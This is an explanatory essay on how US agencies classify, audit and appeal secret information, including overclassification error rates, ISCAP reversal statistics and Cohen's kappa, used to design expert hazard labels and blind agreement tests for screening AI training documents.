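As a starting rule, experts might label a document hazardous if its consequence score is at least 4 and its average on the other three factors is at least 3. The developer would have to test these cutoffs on real documents. Experts should also record a document's benefits, since one that scores highly might be just as useful to people developing a treatment.

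### One fact with opposite labels

Imagine that a leaked Army report named an additive that keeps a chemical weapon from breaking down in storage. Thousands of news stories and several textbooks have repeated the name, but no official has confirmed it. An expert is labeling a news story that mentions the additive in one sentence.

Under the government's test, the name is still Secret because the leak didn't declassify it and the government hasn't officially acknowledged it. An Army analyst who repeats the sentence in a new report must therefore mark it (S). The story is harmless under the added-contribution test, since the model would learn the name anyway, anyone can find it, and the story adds no explanation.

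Now change the history. The Army properly declassified the original report decades ago, and nobody leaked it or wrote about it. A scan is in an online archive that few people visit, and the report explains how much of the additive to use and why earlier attempts failed. Both labels are reversed:

| | News story about the leak | Declassified report |
|---|---|---|
| What the model would lose | 1 | 5 |
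| How hard the fact is to find | 1 | 5 |
| How much the text gathers or explains | 1 | 4 |
| Consequences of misuse | 4 | 4 |
| Government label | Secret | Unclassified |
| Hazard label | Harmless | Hazardous |

### Experts with security clearances

The no-comment policy could cause a problem for developers. Some of the people best qualified to label documents about nuclear weapons hold Energy Department clearances, and the policy forbids them to confirm to outsiders that a public passage is classified or accurate. A hazard label on one paragraph about bomb design might do that. Leaving only the most dangerous passages unlabeled would reveal the same information. Developers should resolve this with the department before hiring these experts. They could also have experts without clearances write the detailed labels and ask those with clearances only about subjects the department has already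 declassified.

The finished labels are sensitive too. A file of public documents marked "hazardous" saves a reader the work of finding the dangerous ones, much like the collections that Energy Department employees may not make. A developer can remove a document from its own corpus without drawing attention to it, but publishing a list of the removed documents would draw attention to all of them. Outside auditors could instead examine a sample under controlled access, and the developer could publish the error rates they find without naming the documents.

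## How a derivative classifier applies the guide

A derivative classifier has to turn a guide's general entries into markings on a particular document. Sometimes the classifier doesn't have the right guide and has to trust markings a stranger put on an earlier document.

### Marking a report from two sources

Suppose an analyst is writing a report on how much warning the new radar would give of a foreign drone. The analyst has the radar's guide and an intelligence report on the drone, dated March 3, 2024. The analyst has no guide that covers the drone, so the intelligence report's own markings have to do instead. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the analyst would:

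1. Match each statement with an entry in the guide, or with the marked paragraph it came from.
2. Copy the level and the date on which the secrecy ends.
3. Attach a list of the sources.
4. Complete the classification authority block, which shows who marked the document, what the markings are based on, and when the document stops being classified.

| Statement in the report | Basis | Marking | Secret until |
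|---|---|---|---|
| The radar can detect aircraft "beyond 200 kilometers" | Guide, entry on the radar's purpose | (U) | |
| The drone flies at 800 kilometers per hour | Intelligence report, paragraph marked (U) | (U) | |
| The drone's cruising altitude | Intelligence report, paragraph marked (S) | (S) | March 3, 2049 |
| The radar would detect the drone 24 minutes before it arrived | Guide, entry on maximum range | (S) | December 1, 2036 |

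The warning time is the easiest to get wrong. The sentence doesn't mention range, but a reader can multiply 24 minutes by the drone's speed and get 320 kilometers. An analyst who looked only for a distance would mark the sentence (U).

The authority block would look like this:

- Classified By: Dana Lee, Analyst, Radar Program Office
- Derived From: Multiple Sources
- Declassify On: 20490303

The block has no line for the reason for the original decision, because derivative classifiers don't carry it over. It has only one declassification date, which must be the latest that applies to any of the sources. The radar's range stops being secret in 2036, but a report that mentions the range will look Secret until 2049 unless someone checks the guide.

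An analyst may also cite a whole guide instead of a particular entry. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) points out that a guide can run to hundreds of pages. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell which entry the analyst meant.

### When the guidance conflicts or runs out

Some entries are too vague to match with anything. Goitein and Shapiro quoted State Department criteria that call for classifying information about certain disputes if its release might "inflame emotions." Two diplomats could easily disagree about whether a particular release might do that.

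Guides can also contradict each other. If a missile program's guide makes the radar's transmitter power Confidential and the radar's own guide makes it Unclassified, the analyst should ask the contacts listed in both guides. The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), an order that binds the department's staff and many of its contractors, requires a derivative classifier to contact the local classification office if the guidance is inconsistent or the classifier can't work out the answer from it. Until the office answers, everyone must protect the document at the more restrictive level.

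Suppose the analyst discovers that the radar loses track of aircraft in heavy rain, and no entry covers this. The analyst can't classify it, however dangerous it seems, because that would be an original decision. Obama's order requires the analyst to protect the information and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The agency should then add the decision to the guide. But a former head of ISOO told Goitein and Shapiro that many derivative classifiers seem unaware of this limit on their authority. They presumably mark the new fact Secret because it resembles other Secret facts.

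A wrongly marked source is harder to deal with because the analyst may have no reason to suspect the marking. An analyst who does suspect it must still treat the information as classified until an authorized official declassifies it.

### One mistake in three documents

An invented example shows how a mistake can spread:

1. **Test report, January 15, 2027.** An engineer gives the transmitter's power but not the antenna's size. The guide makes this Unclassified, but the engineer vaguely remembers an entry about power and marks the paragraph (S). The engineer also forgets to include a declassification date.
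2. **Maintenance plan, 2028.** A planner who doesn't have the guide copies the power figure and its marking. If a source has no declassification date, the regulation requires a date 25 years after the source was written, so the planner enters January 15, 2052.
3. **Repair manual, 2030.** A contractor copies the figure, the marking and the date from the plan. The manual now has a Secret banner, and technicians without a clearance can't read it.

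The planner and the contractor followed the rules. The engineer's mistake made a harmless figure Secret, and because of the missing date, it stayed Secret 15 years longer than the radar's actual range did. The manual cites only the plan, so anyone who doubts the marking has to find the plan, then the test report, and then the guide. Correcting the test report won't correct the later documents unless someone knows they exist. Classified information can spread the same way if the first writer mistakenly marks it (U).

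It is unclear how often this happens, but the errors that contribute to it are fairly common. Inspectors found wrong declassification dates and wrong "Derived From" lines in documents that ISOO checked in fiscal 2024.

The Energy Department's order would probably have stopped this mistake at the second document. The department's derivative classifiers must normally use a guide. For national security information, they may instead rely on a source document for an email, for subjects or offices outside their authority, or with special approval. Even then, the source must have portion markings and a declassification date that hasn't passed. The engineer's test report had no declassification date, so the planner would have had to look for better guidance.

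### How many derivative decisions there are

Fiscal 2017 is the last year with government-wide figures. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* breaks them down by level:

| Level | Original decisions | Derivative decisions (estimated) | Derivative decisions per original one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 1,398 | 9,615,440 | 6,878 |
| Secret | 48,056 | 36,115,335 | 752 |
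| Confidential | 9,047 | 3,710,737 | 410 |
| Total | 58,501 | 49,441,512 | 845 |

The last column shows why one bad guide entry can matter so much. It doesn't measure how often people copied each new decision, since most derivative decisions in any year probably rest on original decisions from earlier years. In fiscal 2010, the overall ratio was only about 340 to one, according to figures cited by Goitein and Shapiro. Both counts had fallen by 2017, but original decisions fell much faster.

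Agencies estimated the derivative figures themselves, and ISOO found the estimates increasingly hard to verify as agencies tried to count a mixture of paper and electronic records. It is also unclear which records should count. Someone who replies "thanks" to a Secret email has to mark the reply for the whole chain of messages, which makes it another classified document. One agency inspected in fiscal 2024 had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, most of which were email replies or forwards. Automated counting, which ODNI began to introduce in 2017, would make the totals more reliable but wouldn't settle whether to include such replies.

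Mark Bradley, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), dropped the statistics from the next report, the *2018 Report to the President*. He wrote in it that the office needed new, uniform and accurate ways to collect data that reflected how agencies work electronically, and that he expected this to take several years. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) noted that the report had shrunk from 69 pages to 12 and no longer counted original decisions. That omission is harder to justify, because ISOO had described the original counts a year earlier as "more closely tracked and more exact."

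### Who may apply a guide

The executive order lets almost anyone with a security clearance classify derivatively, a group that Goitein and Shapiro put at more than 2.4 million people in 2011. They are supposed to lose this authority if they miss their regular training. Of the five agencies whose training ISOO examined in fiscal 2024, only one was removing people with overdue training from classified systems.

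ISOO also found an agency whose guide met all the requirements, but none of the employees it interviewed knew the guide existed. This may have done little damage, since the agency's officials had not made an original classification decision in a long time and the agency probably had few secrets of its own. But an audit of the guide alone would have found nothing wrong.

The Energy Department is much more selective. Its 2014 order, which appears to still be in force, requires each derivative classifier to have a written appointment. The appointment lists the subjects the person may review, such as gas centrifuges or nuclear weapon design, and the offices whose documents they may review. Candidates must be competent in those subjects. Classifiers must retrain every two years. If they miss the deadline, the department suspends their authority, and ends it if they still haven't retrained 90 days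 later. They need separate written permission to review documents in classified subject areas for public release.

These specialists review other people's documents as well as their own. UCOR, one of the department's cleanup contractors, tells staff in its notice *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed* to send even unclassified information for review if its subject has classification guidance. The specialist can then confirm that the document is unclassified, which is part of a derivative classifier's job, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General.

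This system should produce more consistent labels, because fewer people make the decisions and they know the subject. It is also slower and more expensive, and no published error rates show whether the added consistency is worth the extra time and money.

### Why doubt usually leads to more secrecy

Obama's order resolves significant doubt in favor of less secrecy. President Carter had a similar rule for deciding whether to classify, which President Reagan removed. Goitein and Shapiro argue that classifiers often do the opposite, mainly because of their incentives. An employee who releases a secret may face punishment, but Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for overclassifying. Careful review also takes time. Former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted classifying nearly all their drafts and other papers written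 before a decision because they were too busy to check them.

The rule also doesn't fit derivative classifiers very well. It was written for officials who are unsure whether a disclosure would do harm, but a derivative classifier is more likely to be unsure what the guide means. The Energy Department handles that kind of doubt by protecting the document until someone resolves the question. This is sensible if the classification office answers quickly, but if it doesn't, or if nobody asks, the temporary marking becomes permanent.

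Goitein and Shapiro proposed protecting derivative classifiers from punishment if they leave information unclassified because its status is ambiguous. The Energy Department already forbids penalties for mistakenly classifying too much or too little, if the mistake was based on a reasonable interpretation of its guidance.

### Marking tools

Many agencies use software to help with markings, especially in email. A typical tool offers menus of classification levels and common sources, then fills in the banner, portion markings and authority block. In its report for fiscal 2017, ISOO found that agencies with fewer marking errors tended to use these tools. Those agencies also had quality checks and better self-inspections, which may explain part of the difference.

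These tools mostly prevent mistakes of form, such as a missing date. They can't determine whether a warning time reveals a radar's range, and they can make careless decisions easier. Goitein and Shapiro warned that some systems have a default classification level, so a busy employee can classify a message with a few clicks. They wanted software to prompt for a short explanation instead.

A search tool may do more to improve the decisions themselves. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, merged all its guides into one and built a tool for searching it. An employee who can find the right entry in seconds has less reason to copy a marking from an old report.

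### What to copy for hazard labels

Developers should let experts label only the subjects in which they have passed a test, so that a virologist doesn't decide what is hazardous about nerve agents. The software should require experts to select a specific guide topic for every label, including "harmless," with no topic selected by default. If no topic fits or two conflict, the expert should send the document to whoever maintains the guide, and the developer should keep it out of training until the maintainer answers. The guide needn't copy the government's rule of choosing the less restrictive label for borderline documents. For detailed work on pandemic viruses, a developer could reasonably decide that losing a few harmless papers is better than keeping a dangerous one.

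Source markings have no counterpart, because web pages don't come with hazard labels. Experts have to judge each document from its text, which is more work but keeps them from inheriting others' mistakes. Developers could reintroduce inherited mistakes by using software to copy labels to near-identical pages. In that case, each copied label should link to the human decision behind it, so that correcting the decision also corrects every copy.

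## Measuring overclassification and disagreement

Nobody can correct a wrong label, or its copies, without first noticing it. Government auditors have checked thousands of classified documents for mistakes, but their error rates are hard to interpret because they often combine three different faults. The radar from the earlier examples can illustrate them:

- Wrong paperwork: an engineer correctly marks the radar's maximum range Secret but forgets to attach the list of sources.
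- Wrong level: an engineer marks the phrase "beyond 200 kilometers" Secret, although the guide makes it Unclassified.
- Disagreement: a repair manual includes a photograph of a technician next to the antenna. One engineer thinks the photograph gives away the antenna's size, another doesn't, and the guide doesn't settle the question.

Marking software can prevent many of the paperwork errors. Correcting wrong classification levels requires training or better incentives, and reducing disagreements requires a clearer guide. An agency that knows only its combined error rate can't tell which of these fixes it needs.

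### Wrong paperwork

In fiscal 2024, ISOO checked 161 documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, but this is not a rate of overclassification. The most common problem was a missing list of sources, which can occur even when every paragraph is marked correctly. ISOO also looks for documents classified at the wrong level, but it did not publish a separate figure for those. Some documents had the wrong declassification date, which can keep information secret for too long, so a few of the paperwork errors may also have been overclassification.

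The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 led to a larger set of audits by requiring inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to evaluate their agencies' classification programs by 2013 and again by 2016. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) covers 13 agencies, whose inspectors examined 3,797 documents and emails. The table shows some of their results, along with an earlier review of five Pentagon offices from *Managing Sensitive Information*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

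| Agency and year | Documents | With errors, mainly in markings | At a wrong or doubtful level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense (five offices), 2006 | 111 | 83% | 26% |
| Defense, 2013 | 220 | 70% | About 10% |
| Agency for International Development, 2013 | 21 | 76% | None overclassified |
| Health and Human Services, 2013 | 30 | 10% | Not given |
| State, 2013 | 34 | Not given | 3% |
| Energy, 2016 | 232 | 66% | At most 7% |
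| Transportation, 2016 | 70 | 67% | At most 13% |
| Treasury, 2016 | 108 | 90% | Not given |

A high rate of marking errors is weak evidence that documents are classified at the wrong level. At the Agency for International Development, only five of the 21 documents had correct markings, yet none was overclassified. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation* (2013) counted 357 marking errors in 141 documents, about 2.5 per document, but found only isolated cases of overclassification.

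Correct paperwork can be just as uninformative. FBI officials told the Justice Department's auditors that they routinely named the bureau's classification guide as their source without consulting it. An inspector who checked only whether the "Derived From" line named a valid guide would have approved those documents.

### Wrong levels

The figures in the table's last column range from zero to 26%, and none is strong evidence about a whole agency. GAO warned that its sample was not representative of the Defense Department. It also "questioned" the decisions in 29 documents but did not show that they were wrong. The Energy Department's 7% includes documents whose only serious fault was a wrong declassification instruction. The number of inspectors general who found overclassification fell from five in 2013 to three in 2016, but this is poor evidence of progress because the number who did not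 address the question rose from six to nine.

Some of the clearest cases of overclassification involved no real decision. A Pentagon template automatically applied a Secret marking to a report whose only content was that there was "nothing significant to report." A State Department employee copied the markings from an earlier telegram onto a new one that contained nothing classified.

Other cases are harder to judge because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* pointed out, there is no generally accepted definition of overclassification. The inspectors used a working definition from ISOO, which covers any classified information that doesn't meet the standards in Obama's order, including expected damage to national security. An inspector who applies this definition strictly has to judge the damage again, usually knowing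 less about the subject than the official who classified the information. At the Environmental Protection Agency, inspectors thought parts of a scientific report were overclassified, partly because the report itself expressed doubt about the harm. The agency's security office then explained the threat, and the inspectors accepted the explanation.

Checking whether a marking follows its source is easier, but even this is sometimes impossible. In one sample of 49 documents, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General lacked the security clearances to see the sources for 33. It found no misclassification in the other 16.

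This kind of check also can't detect an overcautious guide. If the radar's guide classified the color of the radar's paint as Secret, every document that marked the color Secret would pass. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) did examine 254 guides, and found none that classified information for a reason outside the permitted categories. But one of those categories covers weapons systems in general, so a guide that classified the radar's paint color would probably have passed that test too.

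### Officials' estimates

Officials who have worked with secrets often give much higher figures than the audits. Goitein and Shapiro collected several:

- In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force thought the government could profitably reduce the volume of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%.
- Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, estimated that only 10% of classification was for the legitimate protection of secrets.
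- A senior Defense Department official under President George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%.
- Porter Goss, a former CIA director, gave no number but said that "we overclassify very badly."

At the other extreme, some officials have argued that overclassification does not occur (Richelson, Burr and Blanton, *Dubious Secrets*, 2003). The estimates therefore range from zero to about 90%.

These are opinions, and the people who gave them were probably thinking of different things. McDaniel was describing the purpose of classification, while the 1970 task force was considering what would be worth releasing. Senator John Kerry said in 1993 that of the thousands of pages his committee had examined on missing soldiers, a couple of hundred at most had any "current classification importance." Many of the other pages may have deserved protection when they were written.

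The audits and the opinions could both be roughly right, because auditors mostly check whether a marking follows the rules, while former officials are more likely to ask whether the secret was worth keeping. Richelson and colleagues consider the degree of overclassification impossible to measure. That is fair for the government as a whole, but it seems too pessimistic for a narrow subject with a clear guide.

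### Incentives and the case for caution

The Energy Department's 2016 review found some overclassified documents and no underclassified ones. Carelessness alone would probably produce both kinds of mistake. Goitein and Shapiro attribute this kind of imbalance to incentives, including fear of punishment, lack of time and the advantages that secrecy gives officials. Officials can carry out a policy more easily when Congress, the public and other officials know little about it. Secrecy can also hide misconduct. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official wrote that documents about experiments on humans should be secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

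Employees have little incentive to avoid overclassifying. The inspectors general found no agency that rewarded accurate classification, and none reported penalties for bad decisions. Justice Department employees said they were likely to "err on the side of caution," and some noted that overclassifying had no consequences. Goitein and Shapiro proposed that inspectors general run spot audits of individual employees, with increasing penalties for those who kept failing.

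Some caution by the employees may be rational. Suppose that releasing a real secret does 20 times as much harm as withholding a harmless fact. To minimize expected harm, an employee should then withhold anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being a real secret. Near that cutoff, the employee would withhold about 20 harmless facts for every real secret, and an auditor would find a very high rate of overclassification. Another reason for caution is that nobody can recall a published secret, while a later reviewer can still release a harmless fact that was withheld.

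This argument is sound if the ratio is 20 to 1, but employees have reason to use a much higher one. They may be punished for a leak, while most of the harm from unnecessary secrecy falls on other people. That harm can be serious. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 blamed overclassification, among other things, for discouraging agencies from sharing information that might have helped them anticipate the attacks. Employees will also choose different ratios if nobody gives them one, so their labels will differ even when they agree about the facts. The official who writes the guide should decide how cautious to be and reflect that decision in the entries.

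### Different decisions about the same information

There is less evidence about disagreement, because most audits compare a document with the rules instead of asking two people to mark the same document. The Department of Defense Inspector General came closest by asking derivative classifiers whether they had ever seen similar information at different levels. More than 60% had, and most of them used the higher level in their own documents.

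That choice is sensible until someone resolves the conflict, but if nobody does, the higher marking spreads to later documents. The survey doesn't show how common such conflicts are, since a person who had seen only one in their career would also have answered yes.

The Justice Department's auditors found what looks like a real disagreement over whether to classify passages that cite public laws. Two of the department's divisions had classified such passages. An official in the Criminal Division agreed with the auditors that this was unnecessary, but an official in the National Security Division thought that citing certain laws could reveal what a secret program did. Both views are reasonable, and a guide could settle the matter with one entry. The drug agency's guide, by contrast, had two conflicting entries on information that foreign governments provide in confidence. One made it Secret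 and the other Unclassified, with no explanation of when to use each.

In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general was still warning about both overclassification and underclassification, and its top recommendation was an immediate review of all security classification guides, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022).

### Documents that reviewers censored twice

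Declassification provides more direct comparisons, because agencies sometimes review the same document twice without realizing it. The National Security Archive, a private research group at George Washington University, collects the results. Its best-known example is a December 1974 CIA report on terrorism that included a joke about a plot against the courier flight of the "Government of the North Pole" and its prime minister, S. Claus. One reviewer released the joke in 1997, and another withheld it in 1999.

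A more serious case involves the record of a 1973 conversation between Henry Kissinger and Mao Zedong, which the State Department released in full in 1997. A reviewer of another copy later removed many passages, including a note that Mao had lit his cigar again. Richelson and colleagues think the reviewer didn't know about the earlier release. If so, the reviewer probably made a wrong decision for lack of relevant facts, and the case doesn't show a disagreement between two informed people.

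Cases from the same agency at nearly the same time are better evidence, because the rules and circumstances are less likely to have changed between reviews. John Prados compared two sets of CIA journals from 1975 that the agency had reviewed weeks or months apart. In November 2005 the CIA released text from a congressional resolution about a ship that Cambodia had seized, then withheld the same text in December.

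The CIA also published the same article about Brazilian elections in two weekly magazines, one Top Secret and the other Secret. When the Archive requested both issues in 2001, CIA staff removed a few details from the Top Secret version, such as descriptions of politicians as "corrupt" and "colorless," but apparently released them in the Secret one. Since the article was the same, the reviewers may have been reacting to the magazine's classification.

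The National Security Archive has published hundreds of such examples, according to its *Redactions Declassified File* (2019). They show that reviewers can differ over trivial material, but not how often, because nobody publishes a collection of documents that two reviewers treated alike. Unredacted's *Presidents Daily Briefs Still in the Closet* (2020), however, compared earlier and later releases of some of the intelligence summaries that the CIA prepares for the President, and the most common result was no difference. The text of the brief for June 8, 1967, for example, was the same in 1985, 1993 and 2015. This comparison may overstate the agreement, since later reviewers could have looked up what their predecessors had released.

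### The Clinton emails

Hillary Clinton used a private email server for her work as Secretary of State from 2009 to 2013. Government reviewers later examined the 54,000 pages of email she turned over and decided that some messages contained classified information. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) suggested that the review could be a natural experiment in whether two groups of officials agree about what is secret, since Clinton and her aides were arguably as expert as the reviewers. Much of the public debate instead treated the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers.

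On that view, the two groups disagreed about 6.9% of the emails. But Souza and colleagues acknowledge two serious flaws in the experiment:

- It includes only messages on the private server. The messages that Clinton and her aides sent over secure systems are missing, so nobody can calculate how many secrets they recognized or how often they overclassified.
- It has no comparison group. The figure can't show that Clinton's office was unusually careless without an error rate for the rest of the State Department.

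The reviewers also worked years later and were deciding what the public could read, not whether to send a message over a secure system. The 6.9% therefore does not measure Clinton's carelessness or how much officials disagree in general. Souza and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they had yet to see a controlled experiment on how far officials agree about what to classify, although the government had spent more than $16 billion on protecting classified information in 2015. They called for rigorous, double-blind tests of both classification and declassification.

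### Why 98% agreement can be poor

Even a well-designed test can mislead if it reports only how often two people agree. Suppose two experts each label the same 1,000 documents as hazardous or harmless:

| | Expert B: hazardous | Expert B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: hazardous | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Expert A: harmless | 10 | 975 | 985 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 documents, or 98%, but nearly all of these are documents that neither found suspicious. Of the 25 documents that at least one expert flagged, both flagged only five. If a program that marked everything harmless replaced expert B, agreement would rise to 98.5%.

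Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept flagging the same share of documents:

1. Each expert flags 1.5% of the documents. By chance, both would flag 0.015 × 0.015, or about 0.02% of them.
2. Each expert clears 98.5%. By chance, both would clear 0.985 × 0.985, or about 97.02%.
3. Expected agreement is the sum, about 97.05%.
4. Kappa is the actual agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been: (98 − 97.05) ÷ (100 − 97.05), or about 0.32.

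A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.32 is poor. The same 98% agreement would be impressive if hazardous documents were common. For example, two experts would have a kappa of 0.96 if they both flagged 490 documents, both cleared another 490, and each flagged 10 that the other cleared.

The Clinton emails are an extreme example of this problem. If using the private server counts as labeling a message unclassified, Clinton's office and the reviewers agreed on 93.1% of the emails, but kappa is exactly 0 because someone who gives every document the same label can't do better than chance.

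Kappa is unstable when few documents have the rare label. If the two experts had agreed on eight hazardous documents instead of five, with each still flagging 15, kappa would have been about 0.53. It also depends on how common the label is, so a project can't compare the kappa from a sample full of suspicious documents with the kappa from a random one. And it doesn't show whether either expert is right, since two overcautious experts could agree perfectly and remove many harmless microbiology documents.

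### A blind test for hazard labels

An annotation project should test its guide on people before it trusts the labels. One way to do this is:

1. Choose about 300 documents, mostly ones that already look suspicious, and include many borderline cases.
2. Give them to two experts in the subject who did not write the guide. They should work separately, without seeing each other's labels or a text classifier's score, and cite a guide topic for each decision.
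3. Calculate kappa, and the share of documents flagged by either expert that both flagged. Do this separately for each subject, because a good result in chemistry can hide a bad one in virology.
4. Ask the experts to explain each disagreement, and record whether one of them made a slip, the guide was unclear, or they understood the guide alike and still disagreed about the document.
5. Rewrite the unclear entries and repeat the test with new documents, since the experts will remember the old ones.

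Suppose both experts flag 60 of the 300 documents, each flags 20 that the other clears, and both clear 200. Kappa is about 0.66. Of the 40 disagreements, 10 turn out to be slips, 25 come from unclear entries in the guide, and 5 are differences of judgment. The project should fix the entries first, because more careful experts would still have disagreed about those 25 documents. Someone with the authority to decide the 5 judgment cases should settle them and add the answers to the guide as examples. A third expert should also check some of the documents on which the first two agreed, in case they share a mistake. A few weeks later, each expert should relabel some of their own documents without seeing the earlier labels, because an expert who often contradicts their own decisions will not agree reliably with anyone else.

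## Correcting labels through challenges and appeals

Audits and blind tests find wrong labels only in the documents sampled. For the rest, the government relies on complaints. People with access to a secret can challenge its classification, and anyone else can ask an agency to review a document for release. Decisions on both kinds of complaint can be appealed to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP).

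### Challenges from insiders

Suppose a maintenance supervisor with a clearance notices that a repair manual wrongly marks the new radar's transmitter power Secret. The supervisor can first ask the radar office about it informally, which the Code of Federal Regulations encourages. If that doesn't work, the supervisor can send a written challenge to an original classification authority responsible for the information.

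The supervisor can challenge the marking just by asking why the figure is classified, or why it is at that level, without having to prove that the marking is wrong or work for the agency that classified the figure. Insiders can also ask why something is not classified, so they can correct missing labels as well as excessive ones. Agencies must ensure that nobody retaliates against anyone who brings a challenge in good faith. They must also handle challenges separately from public requests, so that the supervisor doesn't wait in the same queue as historians and journalists.

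An agency doesn't have to process a challenge if someone challenged the same information within the past two years, or if the information is the subject of a pending lawsuit. Under ISCAP's bylaws, which CustomsMobile republishes, the panel also won't hear an insider's appeal if the information has been through a Freedom of Information Act or mandatory declassification review in the past two years. A historian's request for the same information could therefore keep the supervisor's appeal from reaching the panel.

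### Requests from the public

Outsiders use mandatory declassification review, which requires an agency to consider releasing a particular document or set of documents. The deadlines are longer than for insiders:

| | Insider challenge | Mandatory declassification review |
|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Anyone authorized to hold the information | Anyone |
| Agency's first decision | 60 days, or a later date that the agency gives | One year |
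| If there is no first decision | Can go to ISCAP after 120 days | Can go to ISCAP after one year |
| Agency's decision on an internal appeal | 90 days | 180 days |
| If the agency denies the internal appeal or misses the deadline | Can go to ISCAP | Can go to ISCAP |

Requesters have deadlines too. One person appealed to the FBI on August 24, 2021, and got no answer within 180 days. ISCAP rejected that person's later appeal, explaining in a letter that it would have accepted the appeal only between February 20 and April 21, 2022. The FBI still had to process the original appeal, but the requester could no longer appeal the delay to ISCAP.

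Agencies rarely decide a request within a year, according to *Unlocking History* (2024), an article in LLRX, an online journal about legal research. More than half of the panel's cases reached it because an agency missed a deadline, as ISOO acknowledged in August 2026. New rules in ISOO's *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026) let the panel send these cases back. The panel's staff have up to 30 days to notify the agency, which then gets another year for a first decision or another 180 days for an internal appeal. This could free the panel to concentrate on real disputes, but some requesters who have already waited years will wait longer, and the rules set no penalty for missing the second deadline.

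When the panel takes a case, its staff collect the documents and prepare briefing books. Representatives of the member agencies then consult specialists and compare the documents with earlier official releases before the members decide. If an agency loses, its head has 60 days to appeal to the President before the panel releases anything.

### ISCAP's record

In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 mandatory review appeals, covering 33 documents and 436 pages. ISOO reported these outcomes:

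| Outcome | Documents | Share of documents | Pages | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released in full | 20 | 61% | 140 | 32% |
| Released in part | 6 | 18% | 258 | 59% |
| Upheld as classified | 7 | 21% | 38 | 9% |

The panel thus reversed the agency at least partly for 79% of the documents, which contained 91% of the pages. The 91% figure overstates how much text the panel released, because it counts every page of the six partly released documents. Those documents averaged 43 pages each, and the panel may have withheld some of their pages completely. Only 32% of the pages were in documents that the panel released in full.

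The panel's longer record is similar. It decided on 3,168 documents between 1996 and 2019 and released three quarters of them at least in part, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). Two earlier totals differed, with an ISOO report from the panel's first few years putting the rate at 83% and the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* quoting a later total of 64%.

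| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Upheld | Reversed at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First few years | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% | 83% |
| First 1,195 documents | 1,195 | 24% | 40% | 36% | 64% |
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% | 75% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% | 77% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% | 53% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% | 79% |

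The share of documents released in full in fiscal 2024 was almost twice the long-run share, but this probably doesn't mean that the panel has become more open. A single appeal about Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War supplied 18 of the 33 documents, so that one case could have changed the year's figures completely. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*, a page of recent announcements, lists an annual report for fiscal 2025, so newer figures exist.

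The panel's main problem is its backlog, which grew from 221 appeals in fiscal 2010 to 1,286 in fiscal 2019 and was about 1,200 in fiscal 2024. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to decide them all. The backlog is shrinking slightly faster than that, because in fiscal 2024 the panel also closed 44 appeals that were invalid or withdrawn and received only 34 new ones. On August 31, 2026, it released 38 documents, the newest from 1975, in response to an appeal from 2008.

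### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The panel reviews only documents that people request and then contest, and these are far from typical. A reversal rate of 79% therefore doesn't mean that agencies wrongly classify about 79% of their secrets.

A few experienced requesters file most of the appeals. Three researchers had filed 820 of the 1,195 appeals that LLRX counted as pending in 2024. Such requesters know their subjects and what other archives have already released, so they can often guess which refusals are weak. Between 2015 and 2019, the panel released at least part of 93% of the documents it reviewed for Peter Pesavento, a historian (227 of 244), but only 69% of those it reviewed for William Burr of the National Security Archive (66 of 95). The release rate varies with the requester, perhaps because Pesavento chose better cases or asked about less sensitive subjects.

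The panel also does some selection, giving priority to old appeals, first-time requesters and issues it hasn't decided before. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the rate.

Imagine two agencies that have each classified a million documents. One makes very few mistakes, and the other is wrong half the time. Fifty documents from each agency reach an appeals panel that never makes a mistake itself:

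| | Careful agency | Careless agency |
|---|---|---|
| Documents wrongly classified | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Overall error rate | 1% | 50% |
| Wrongly classified documents appealed | 40 | 40 |
| Correctly classified documents appealed | 10 | 10 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |

The two agencies have identical reversal rates. A wrongly classified document is about 400 times as likely to reach the panel as a correctly classified one at the careful agency, but only four times as likely at the careless agency. Without knowing how good requesters are at finding mistakes, nobody can infer the error rate from the reversal rate.

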